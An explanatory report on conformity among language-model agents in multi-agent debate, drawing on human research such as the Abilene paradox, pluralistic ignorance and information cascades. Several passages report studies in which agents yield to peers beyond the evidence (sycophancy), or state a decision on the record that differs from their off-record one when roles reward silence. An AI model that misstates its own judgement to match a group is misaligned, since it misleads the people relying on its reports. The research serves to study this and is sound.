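# Do language-model agents publicly endorse group answers they privately rate lower?

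## What it means for an agent to agree in public and disagree in private

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers increasingly run several copies of a model together, have them read and criticise one another's answers, and use whatever the group settles on. Each copy, with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation, is an *agent*. The word has a broader sense in software, where Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, uses it for a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agents in most experiments on group agreement only read and write messages, and two members of the same group may differ only in the text they receive.

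A group of language-model agents could announce a unanimous answer even though each member would choose a different one if asked privately. Social psychologists have described this pattern in people for decades. Whether it occurs among agents depends a good deal on what counts as an agent's private view.

### How a debate runs

The usual way to put agents in a group is *multi-agent debate*. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a controlling program first sends the question to each agent separately, and each writes an answer with its reasoning. The program then sends each agent the other agents' replies in a new message and asks for an updated response. It repeats this with the updated responses for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. The agents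 nearly always converged, although the method doesn't guarantee it.

One of their illustrations is a school arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. One agent got it right on its first try, with 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. The other set up the wrong equation and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. A round later it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and answered 595. That last message doesn't show whether the agent had found its mistake or just adopted the other answer. The procedure provides no way to find out, because everything an agent writes goes to the others.

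Designers expect the exchange to correct errors because copies of one model often make different mistakes on the same question. Each agent can then compare a bad step in one solution with a good step in another. Facts that the model is unsure of tend to vary from copy to copy, and Du and colleagues found that agents dropped many of these from their final answers. They also saw groups reach the right answer after every first answer had been wrong, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. On arithmetic problems, with the ChatGPT of the time, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. However, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) lists several later comparisons in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a vote over repeated samples.

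Agents in a debate read one another's answers, so their errors are no longer independent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, illustrate the value of independence with Francis Galton's 1907 report that the median of nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was close to the true figure. Individual guesses were poor, but their errors were independent and cancelled out. Debate can still help, because a member who is right may persuade those who are wrong, but only if members who disagree say so.

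### Sycophancy, compliance and conversion

In an early study of debate between agents, Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggested that training on instructions or human feedback might be the cause. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The tendency to agree with a user or another agent beyond what the evidence warrants is called *sycophancy*. Researchers first studied it in models that shifted their answers towards a user's stated views.

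An agent is sycophantic if it agrees with others more than the evidence warrants, whether or not it would give the same answer in private. Social psychologists call it *compliance* when someone goes along with a group in public but keeps their private answer, and *conversion* when their private answer changes too.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished *normative* influence, the pressure to meet other people's expectations, from *informational* influence, where one takes another person's judgement as evidence about the world. They noted that people under normative influence can say things they disbelieve. They gave students a line-matching task adapted from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which the other participants sometimes unanimously gave a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the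 others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group, against 5.92 for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, students behind partitions averaged 12.47 such errors. Even without that incentive, students behind partitions made more errors than people judging alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence.

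The psychologist Herbert Kelman defined compliance as accepting influence in order to win a favourable reaction or avoid an unfavourable one. Compliance in this sense depends on the influencing party being able to observe the behaviour. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recounts a 1958 experiment that tested this. Black college freshmen heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision, then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions of observation. Their change of opinion depended on whether the speaker could see their answers when the speaker had power over rewards, but not when the speaker was credible. Kelman called the change produced by the credible speaker internalization, and placed a third process, identification, between it and compliance. Serge Moscovici used the later term "conversion" in 1980 in work on how minorities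 influence majorities. In this report, it covers any change of the private answer, for good reasons or bad.

Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, which concerns why someone yields, is easy to confuse with the distinction between compliance and conversion, which concerns whether their private view changes. Someone who yields to normative pressure may well change their private view too. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports both normative and informational conformity in language models, measured by the share of votes that agents cast for the option their peers favoured. For either kind of conformity, this measure doesn't show whether an agent complied or converted.

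### Three reviewers and two proposals

Suppose three agents review two proposals, A and B, and each scores them out of ten before seeing anything from the others. All three prefer B. Then an enthusiastic comment about A appears in the discussion, and all three endorse A. The table shows what each agent might answer at that point in a separate, hidden call.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
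|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before the discussion | A 5, B 7 | A 6, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |
| Public statement after the comment | endorses A | endorses A | endorses A |
| Hidden scores after the comment, if they complied | A 5, B 7 | A 6, B 7 | A 4, B 8 |
| Hidden scores after the comment, if they converted | A 8, B 6 | A 8, B 6 | A 8, B 6 |

The first row is the *independent judgement*, the second is the *public statement*, and the last two are possible *concurrent private answers*. The first two rows alone show three reviewers switching from B to A, but not whether the switch is compliance or conversion. Showing that a reviewer is endorsing the proposal it rates lower requires comparing its public statement with a private answer from the same moment, after the same comment. Conversion is not necessarily a failure. If the comment pointed out that B's budget does not add up, for example, 8 and 6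 are the better scores.

Many studies call the first row "private", which affects how their results should be read. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four agents decide 480 workplace and compliance cases alone, then showed them ambiguous comments attributed to colleagues and asked for a public decision. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. After seeing the comments, the agents reported only a public decision and a guess at what the others had privately decided, so the fall could be compliance, conversion or a mixture. When the experimenters revealed the others' earlier private decisions, that model recovered nearly all the correct answers it had lost. This hints that the change was shallow, but the disclosure also gave the agents new evidence, usually in favour of the right answer.

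Mansuri and colleagues come closer to the comparison the question needs. Their agents first answer independently. In each later round, an agent receives the task, the evidence disclosed so far and the others' latest public answers. The program then prompts it twice with that material, once for the recommendation the panel will see and once with the line "This response is private and is never shown to anyone on the panel." They count a round as "withholding" whenever an agent publicly states the majority's answer against its own *previous* private answer, even if its private answer has changed too. If *c* is the rate of such rounds among all the chances to dissent, and *a* is the share of them in which the new private answer matches the majority, then compliance in the sense used here occurs at rate *c*(1 − *a*) and conversion at rate *ca*. With *c* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.7, for example, agents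 would "withhold" in 60% of cases but comply in only 18%.

Asking for the public and private answers in a single reply would take fewer model calls, but it changes how many rounds count as compliance. Mansuri and colleagues found that many rounds classed as conversion when the answers come from separate calls look like compliance when they come from one reply, because the private answer in the joint reply has not yet moved to the majority. The timing of the private question can also affect the results. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked the hidden question between rounds of a ten-agent conversation, so an agent that spoke early might have changed its answer in response to a later speaker. They therefore checked their results on turns with no message between the public statement and the hidden question.

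An answer can also change because someone asks again. Reviewer 2 scores the proposals one point apart, so it might put A ahead if asked a second time, even with no comment in between. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measures this by letting agents reconsider without any input from peers. Without this control, some changes that would have happened anyway will be counted as peer influence.

### What "private" can mean for an agent

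A person who keeps quiet in a meeting still disagrees after leaving it. Very little in an agent corresponds to this. The Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's instructions for developers, describe the company's standard interface as stateless: the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request, and earlier turns attributed to the model need not have come from it. A newer beta feature stores the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. Between calls, the model's weights stay the same while the text accumulates, so, in the words of Huang and colleagues, "an agent's state is its context".

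A hidden call is therefore a second output from the same model under a somewhat different prompt, and it doesn't directly show what the agent believed while it was speaking. Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect the answer. Huang and colleagues had three agents in each group insist on a false answer, then put the hidden question to the other agents in two wordings. At the end, 58.8% gave the false answer when asked to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, and 53.1% did when asked for their own view. Between the two wordings, the share fell from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma and hardly changed for Mistral. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), hiding one small model's own earlier answer from it changed how often it gave in to the majority from 8% to 89%. This matters for Mansuri and colleagues' hiring-panel task, where the public and private prompts are similar but only the public one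 repeats the agent's previous recommendation.

Hidden answers are still useful. If two calls differ only in who will read the reply, the difference between the replies is an effect of the audience and shows how the agent behaves in a group. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. They gave two agents workplace roles and asked for each decision both on and off the record, with the same public history. The on-record and off-record decisions differed about 3% of the time at baseline and about 40% of the time when the roles gave the agents something to lose by disagreeing openly. Random variation between calls would not produce that pattern. They nonetheless warn that the off-the-record reply is "not a privileged readout of belief", and Mansuri and colleagues say much the same about the hidden answers in their own study.

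Private disagreement is also harder to interpret when the experimenter writes the private view into the prompt, as in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026). The agent then has an assigned opinion to conceal or reveal, and it may treat that opinion quite differently from a judgement it reached by working on the question.

### Hidden answers, probabilities and activations

Researchers use three kinds of evidence of an agent's private view, most commonly its hidden answers. The second is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, which researchers can read if the model's developer exposes it. These probabilities can show that the model's support for an answer has weakened even when it still chooses that answer, but like hidden answers, they depend on the prompt. The third is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, from which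 researchers try to decode information that the text leaves out.

Whichever window they use, most studies record a choice. In the study by Sheshanarayana and colleagues, agents pick one of three actions, and in the one by Mansuri and colleagues, they usually name a candidate or an option. If an agent publicly endorses A but privately chooses B, it privately ranks A lower. But the choice doesn't show how much lower, so it can't distinguish Reviewer 2, who is nearly indifferent, from Reviewer 3, who thinks B is twice as good. It also misses partial movement. A reviewer whose private scores went from 4 for A and 8 for B to 6 for A and 7 for B would still choose B.

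Fewer studies collect ratings. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues surveyed agents, asking them to rate, among other things, their confidence and their willingness to defend their position. Qian used answer probabilities to measure how strongly an agent would endorse its own earlier statement after a peer had argued against it. With Qwen3.8-27B, the most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability of the option the model had chosen barely changed.

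## The Abilene paradox and pluralistic ignorance in people

People sometimes behave like the three fictional reviewers, who all preferred B but all endorsed A. The best-known description of this behavior comes from Jerry Harvey, a professor of management science at George Washington University, who wrote about his own family.

### The trip to Abilene

Harvey (1974), in *The Abilene Paradox*, recalls a 104°F July afternoon when he and his wife were visiting her parents in Coleman, Texas. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner at a cafeteria, and his wife said she would like to go. Harvey thought it was a terrible idea, because there was a dust storm and the car had no air conditioning, but he said it sounded good to him and that he hoped her mother wanted to come. Her mother said that of course she did. After they got home four hours later, having eaten a bad meal,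 his mother-in-law said she would rather have stayed and had gone only because the other three were so keen. Each of the others had gone along for much the same reason. His father-in-law hadn't wanted to go either, and had suggested the trip because he thought his visitors might be bored.

Harvey argued that organisations often act against what their members want because they fail to manage agreement. The members privately agree about what the problem is and what to do about it, but they misstate their views to one another, and the group acts on that false information. Afterwards they blame one another, which Harvey called "phony conflict" because they had all wanted the same thing from the start.

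His main business case is a company he calls Ozyx. A consultant spoke separately to the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager about an expensive project. Each said that it would fail and that he had not told the other two. The president worried about bad publicity and the vice-president's ulcer. The vice-president thought he would probably lose his job if he questioned the project, and the research manager was writing progress reports ambiguous enough for his superiors to read as they liked. At the budget meeting, everyone praised the project and voted to continue it. They took about eight months to admit that they agreed it would fail, and by then it was nearly too late. The company missed a payroll and went through two years of cuts.

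According to Harvey, people in this position know what they ought to do but imagine being fired or branded disloyal if they do it. Some of the risk is real, but he saw an underlying fear of separation from other people, which leads them into failures that separate them anyway. He recommends that one member, of any rank, call the group together, admit to having doubts and ask where the others stand. He quotes Jeb Magruder, who told the Senate committee investigating Watergate that any of those involved could probably have stopped the bugging plan by fighting it.

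Very little of this evidence comes from measurement. Harvey thought of the family story two hours before a talk in 1971, when he needed an example. In an epilogue to a later reprint, he concedes that he "cannot prove scientifically that the Abilene Paradox actually occurs", and that his in-laws may have wanted to go and changed their story after a miserable dinner. The Watergate witnesses may also have changed their story. By 1973 they had good reason to say they had never liked the plan, and Magruder also testified that they thought the information could be useful. Ozyx is better evidence because the consultant asked each man in private while the project was still running, but it is a single company that Harvey picked as an illustration.

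In a commentary printed with the article, the management scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter divides the paradox into two parts: people misjudge what the others think, and they are unwilling to say what they think themselves. Social psychologists had been studying the first part since the 1920s and had collected data on it.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In 1924 the psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions". He argued that people need to know what their peers think but have to infer it from limited and sometimes misleading information. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the present term to a 1931 book by Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most White fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. These members believed they were outnumbered, and they consistently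 voted for exclusion. Richard Schanck, who studied a small and largely Methodist community at about the same time, found that residents thought their neighbours were more conservative than themselves on several issues, in large part because of one especially vocal and devout resident. Katz and Schanck later described such cases as ones where "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

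Philosophers have tried to make this exact. Grosz (2020), in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, starts from a definition by Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen and adds the social cost in the third condition. A group is in pluralistic ignorance about a proposition P when its members:

1. all believe P;
2. all believe that everyone else believes not-P;
3. all act as if they believed not-P, because they see a potential social cost in doing otherwise;
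4. all take the others' actions as strong evidence that the others believe not-P.

Few real groups are this uniform, so researchers ask each member for their private attitude and their estimate of the typical member's attitude, then compare the averages. Suppose five students rate their own comfort with heavy drinking at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and guess that the average student's comfort is 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 respectively. The true average is 4 and the average guess is 6, so the students overestimate the group's comfort by two points on average. Their guesses also rise with their own ratings, which illustrates the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that other people resemble oneself. Miller points out that this effect can occur alongside pluralistic ignorance.

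Scoring individuals is harder. Many researchers subtract a person's own attitude from their estimate of others' attitudes. Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017), in *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, object that this loses information. On a six-point scale where 4 means slightly positive, someone who answers 6 for themselves and 4 for others thinks everybody is in favour, while someone who answers 4 and 2 thinks the others are against. Both score −2, but only the second has a reason to keep quiet.

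### Why people misread one another

Pluralistic ignorance is odd because people take each other's behaviour at face value while knowing that their own is a front. Miller and McFarland (1987), in *Pluralistic Ignorance*, proposed that people see fear of embarrassment as a sufficient reason for their own behaviour but not for anyone else's. In their first experiment, people rated themselves higher than the average person on traits that lead to social inhibition. In the second, participants could ask the experimenter to clear up a confusing assignment, which was useful but potentially embarrassing. They avoided asking and overestimated how many others would ask. In the third, whole groups faced the same choice, and confused participants who admitted that embarrassment had stopped them from asking assumed that the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused. Students who sit silently through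 a confusing lecture seem to reason the same way about their classmates' silence.

People also overestimate how much of their private reaction shows. A director who voices a mild reservation may think it came across as an objection, while the rest of the board heard support. Miller connects this with how people often compromise by trying to signal what they think without looking disloyal or prudish, and tend to believe the signal is clearer than it is.

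Bjerring and colleagues think that the resulting belief is often rational, because a new student who sees everyone at a party drinking heavily has good evidence that they enjoy it. Grosz replies that the student is also drinking heavily without enjoying it, and has no good reason to think that this is unusual. The student should therefore suspend judgement about the others. That seems right as a standard for careful reasoners, but people make the mistake even though everyone in the room has the information needed to avoid it.

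### Drinking, boardrooms and work outside the home

Much of the data on pluralistic ignorance comes from studies of campus drinking. In a 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz, students chose from five statements the one closest to their own attitude and the one closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, which accepted occasional drunkenness if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive ones. Over 60% chose one of those two to describe the campus attitude. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports these figures and summarises 1993 work by Prentice and Miller. In that work, students from all four college years rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student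 and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform opinion was. The men showed conversion over time, as their private attitudes moved towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student.

Boards of directors are closer than a campus to Harvey's cases and to a panel of agents, because a few people meet repeatedly and hear everything that anyone says. In 2005, James Westphal and Michael Bednar reported a survey of outside directors at poorly performing, medium-sized American companies. Directors tended to underestimate how much their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. When they did, they were less likely to raise those concerns in meetings, and the company was more likely to persist with the strategy.

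These surveys can show that a misperception exists, but testing whether it sustains a practice requires correcting it. Schroeder and Prentice did this with 452 first-year students at Princeton, each of whom attended one of two kinds of discussion at the start of term. In the first, students saw evidence that they misjudge each other's comfort with drinking and were invited to talk about it. The second covered making responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students who had attended the first reported drinking significantly less than those who had attended the second. There was no untreated group because the university objected to leaving anyone without a discussion.

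Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott ran a cleaner test in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020. They gathered 500 young married men from Riyadh in sessions of about 30 men from the same area and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87% said yes, and most underestimated how many others in their session had said the same. The experimenters told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who were not. Some months later, about 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

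Disclosure doesn't always work so well. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) tested it with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). Telling them about the real consensus had almost no effect on climate action. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the estimated effect was tiny and its uncertainty range included zero. Perhaps few of these people had been holding back because of what they thought others believed. Unlike a man who wants his wife to work but fears the neighbours' disapproval, someone who believes in climate change may not act on it because doing so is expensive.

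### Majorities, minorities and the fear of speaking

In Solomon Asch's original version of the line-matching task, from the 1950s, all but one person in each group secretly worked for the experimenter. The real participants went along with the unanimous wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made such errors. In interviews afterwards, some said they had known the majority was wrong, and others had come to doubt their own eyes. A single dissenter in the group sharply reduced conformity.

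Asch's participant faces a real, unanimous public majority, but the confederates are following a script, so only the participant has a private view to suppress. The experiment shows that people yield, but it can't show a group agreeing on something its members privately reject. The same limit applies to any experiment in which a language-model agent faces scripted peers.

Harvey's idea overlaps more with *groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way small, cohesive groups of competent people make bad decisions. Janis listed an illusion of unanimity among its symptoms. But groupthink also covers cases in which members come to believe in the plan because their wish for agreement dulls their judgement. Harvey thought that many of Janis's examples were really mismanaged agreement, and that people who blame group pressure are often excusing themselves for not having spoken. He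 gave the hypothetical example of a researcher who interviews a lynch mob anonymously and finds that few members wanted a hanging and that each joined in because the rest seemed to want one.

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the *spiral of silence* describes how such a situation can develop. A vocal minority looks like a majority. Members of the real majority fear isolation, so they fall silent or conform, which makes the minority look even larger. Meeting more people then doesn't correct the impression, because they are conforming too.

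*Preference falsification* is the economist Timur Kuran's term for an individual misrepresenting what they want because of perceived social pressure. It does not require the individual to be mistaken about other people. Grosz imagines a dictator who has had advisers killed for disagreeing with him. An adviser who privately thinks a policy unsound will praise it, and so will the others. If she thinks about it, she will realise that she cannot infer their opinions from their praise. She might even know for certain that they all agree with her, and she would still praise the policy. Knowing the others' opinions would not protect an adviser who spoke up, whereas in Coleman one honest remark before the drive would probably have prevented the trip.

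Private opinion can also change while public statements stay the same. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and colleagues had groups of six people name the colour of blue slides, with two confederates in each group consistently saying "green". The real participants said "green" about 8% of the time, against less than 1% in groups without confederates. In a follow-up, participants then sorted ambiguous blue-green shades in private. Those who had heard the minority called more of the shades green, even when they had not agreed with it aloud. Moscovici concluded that majorities tend to produce public compliance and minorities private conversion. His later claim that a minority can change the afterimage people see has had mixed results in replications. The more modest finding, that minorities affect private and indirect measures more than public ones, has held up better in reviews of many studies. A group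 can therefore look more united behind the majority than it has privately become, even if no member misjudged the others at the start.

### What critics dispute

Researchers disagree about what "pluralistic ignorance" means. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman wanted to reserve the term for people who accurately perceive misleading information, such as a student who hears only the loudest voices on campus. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White excluded those cases and kept the term for people who see others behave just as they do but infer that those others think the opposite. Miller, who helped to run several of the classic experiments, accepts both uses and doubts that one theory could cover them. He compares the term with "self-fulfilling prophecy", which has been useful for describing both bank runs and teachers' expectations of pupils without a single theory behind it. That is a fair defence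 of the research programme, but Miller concedes that researchers have mostly found cases by chance and explained them afterwards. He also concedes that nobody has a broadly applicable method for producing the effect, so the research can't support a confident forecast for a new kind of group.

A more damaging objection is that researchers usually learn people's private views by asking them, and the answers may be wrong. If students say that they drink less, or like drinking less, than they believe others do, the sociologist Lisa Wade notes, then they are wrong about either the others or themselves. Only the first is pluralistic ignorance. In the second case, the survey would show a gap between private views and the perceived norm that doesn't exist. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* makes a related point about surveys of which norms people want: those who hide their opinion from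 their neighbours may also hide it from the interviewer, so the survey would miss a real gap.

Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this with a *list experiment*. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular item. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates support for the sensitive statement. The experiment still showed a large majority in favour of women working outside the home. The choice between the service and the gift card also helps, because men who chose the service gave up the gift card. The drinking studies are weaker on this point because Schroeder and Prentice relied on students' own reports even for the outcome, which was how much they drank.

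Misperception and silence can each cause the other. Board members may keep quiet because they misjudge their colleagues, or they may misjudge their colleagues because everyone keeps quiet around a chair who dislikes debate. A single survey cannot distinguish the two cases. Miller describes a loop in which people who conceal their opinions because of a false impression add to the false impression that others get. Random assignment can isolate one half of that loop, the effect of misperception on behavior. In Riyadh, the experimenters changed only what men knew about the others, and some of the men acted differently, so misperception must have been holding some of them back. It was not holding all of them back, as more than two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card.

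A simpler reason that correcting a belief can fail is that one likely rebuke can be enough to keep someone quiet, whatever the majority thinks. Miller gives the example of White parents in the 1950s United States who learn that most other White parents would also let their children play with Black children. They may still not allow it if even a few neighbours would object.

### Four predictions for agents

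If groups of agents make trips to Abilene, four things should be true of them, and researchers can test each one separately.

1. **Private dissent.** After the discussion, most members' concurrent private answers differ from the group's answer.
2. **Public endorsement.** Those same members state the group's answer where the others can read it.
3. **Overestimated support.** When asked what the others privately think, members name more supporters than there are.
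4. **Release by disclosure.** When members learn the others' true private answers, they stop endorsing the group's answer in public.

Agents that met only the first two predictions would show a public-private gap, but they might be more like the dictator's advisers than like Harvey's family. People and agents could differ most on the third prediction. People misjudge each other partly because they think they are unusually timid. Agents running on the same model are alike, so an agent that assumed the others were also holding back would often be right. But if the only evidence in its context is four messages endorsing A, it may well report that four agents support A.

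Disclosure can also give agents new evidence about the right answer, as it did in the study by Sheshanarayana and colleagues, which complicates the fourth prediction. The clearest sign that disclosure had broken a false agreement would therefore be public statements that return to unchanged private answers. Later experiments test some of these predictions, some by giving agents an opinion to hide and others by recording the answers that agents reach themselves.

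Even if all four predictions held, the human explanation might not apply to agents. An agent in a typical debate has no career, and no reputation that outlasts the transcript unless a developer gives it memory. Embarrassment and fear of exclusion have no obvious counterpart in agents either. Harvey saw loneliness as the root cause of the paradox, and nothing about how a debate program works would make an agent lonely.

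Training could produce similar behaviour in other ways. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreeable ones, the model may learn to agree, as Du and colleagues suspected their debaters had. Models also learn from a lot of text in which junior staff defer to senior staff, so a prompt that describes a meeting might lead them to defer without any fear. Role instructions can give an agent a stake directly, as they did in the study by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues. Some people hold back for the more respectable reason that they think the majority is entitled to decide. Instructing an agent to help the group reach consensus gives it almost the same motive.

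## Formal models of groups that agree against their members' judgement

Economists, sociologists and engineers have modelled groups by writing simple rules for how one member responds to the others, then working out what the whole group does. Each of the models below can produce a group that agrees on the wrong thing, but only some produce members who privately disagree.

### Information cascades

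An *information cascade* begins when a person's best choice is to copy earlier choices, regardless of their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) used the idea to explain why people conform and why fashions collapse so easily. In the model, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why.

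Suppose agents must choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time, independently of the others' signals. An agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own signal.

Agent 1 follows its signal. If agent 1 chose A and agent 2's signal is for B, the two signals cancel out and agent 2 follows its own. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals. Suppose both agents chose A and agent 3's signal is for B. Each signal for A multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, and each signal for B divides them by 7/3. The odds are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, which is a 70% chance that A is right, so agent 3 chooses A. It would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so agent 4 learns nothing from its choice. Agent 4 and everyone after it are therefore in the same position as agent 3.

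*Steering the Herd* (2025) states the general condition under which a choice reveals the signal behind it. If signals have accuracy *q*, the probability of A, judged from the earlier choices, must be between 1 − *q* and *q*. In the example that range is 30% to 70%, and two choices of A raise the probability to about 84%, above that range.

The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. After a split, agent 3 starts afresh and the next pair of signals has the same probabilities. A cascade eventually starts, and it is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin instead, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the probability of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

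When nine such agents vote independently, the group is wrong about 10% of the time, and with 25 agents it is wrong about 2% of the time. The cascade is wrong about 16% of the time however many agents join, because later agents add no information. A better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If agent 1 is right 75% of the time and the others 70%, agent 2 should follow agent 1 even when its own signal disagrees, and so should everyone else. The group is then wrong 25% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first.

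Agents in a cascade agree sincerely, so their agreement is conversion rather than compliance. In a long wrong cascade, about 70% of the later agents have signals pointing to the right answer, but each of them now thinks the wrong answer is more likely and says so. If asked privately after the discussion, they would give the same answer as in public, and only their independent judgements would differ.

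Cascading agents should also respond to the quality of the evidence, not to who is watching. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave language models a problem of this kind, in which they saw a private clue of stated accuracy and then the decisions of one to three advisers. In its investment cases, the clue and the advisers are each right 70% of the time, so an agent with a contrary clue should follow two advisers who agree. A cascade should be easy to break. In the example above, even after a thousand agents have chosen A, one new public signal for B, as accurate as an agent's own, is enough to make the next agent use its own signal again. Social pressure, by contrast, would probably get harder to break as more agents joined.

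A cascade needs agents that speak in turn or see a running total. The usual debate procedure leaves less room for one, because every agent answers once before reading the others' answers. If agents weigh those first answers equally, they end up with the majority's choice, as they would in a vote. Debaters also give reasons, which may reveal the evidence behind their choices. When people can see earlier signals as well as choices, a long enough run of contrary signals will reverse a mistaken trend.

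### When copies make the same mistakes

The figures of 16% and 10% both assume that agents' errors are independent. Copies of one language model draw their answers independently on any given question, but their chance of being right varies from question to question. A model that is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest is still right 70% of the time overall. But a cascade of its copies errs about 26% of the time, and a vote of nine copies errs about 25% of the time because the majority is nearly always wrong on the hard questions.

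Discussion therefore did these copies almost no harm, because they would have agreed on the same wrong answers without it. A unanimous wrong answer from copies of one model is weak evidence of conformity unless the experimenter also has their independent judgements.

Different models tend to make the same errors, so combining their votes helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers a set of language inference problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each model answered without seeing the others' answers, and the results were compared with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so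 the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges and 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one.

As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same effective number to approximate how often a majority vote is right. For nine agents who are each right 70% of the time, its formula gives a majority error rate of about 26% at the correlation Kohli measured. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI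 agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, adds that correlation can change how many votes a committee should require to accept something.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes shared error look even more like consensus. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

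### Separate private and expressed opinions

For a group to agree insincerely, each member needs two opinions. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, give everyone a private opinion and an expressed one, both of which can run from 0 to 1. The private opinion moves towards what other people express, but a stubborn person's stays close to where it began. The expressed opinion follows a separate rule:

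expressed opinion = φ × private opinion + (1 − φ) × average opinion expressed in the previous round

The weight φ measures how well an agent resists pressure to conform in public. If φ is 0.4, an agent whose private support for a proposal is 0.3, in a group whose average expressed support is 0.8, expresses support of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60. If it has to answer yes or no and says yes to anything above 0.5, it says yes in public even though its private support is low enough for a no. With φ above 0.6, it would have said no in public.

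Ye and colleagues use the two rules to reproduce three reactions that Asch described among people facing a unanimous wrong majority.

| Reaction | Private openness to influence | φ | Private view | Public view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays independent | low | high | keeps it | keeps it |
| Converts | high | any | changes it | changes it |
| Complies | low | low | keeps it | changes it |

These settings were chosen from Asch's descriptions of his participants, so the match shows that the equations can represent all three reactions, but not that they can predict who will have which reaction.

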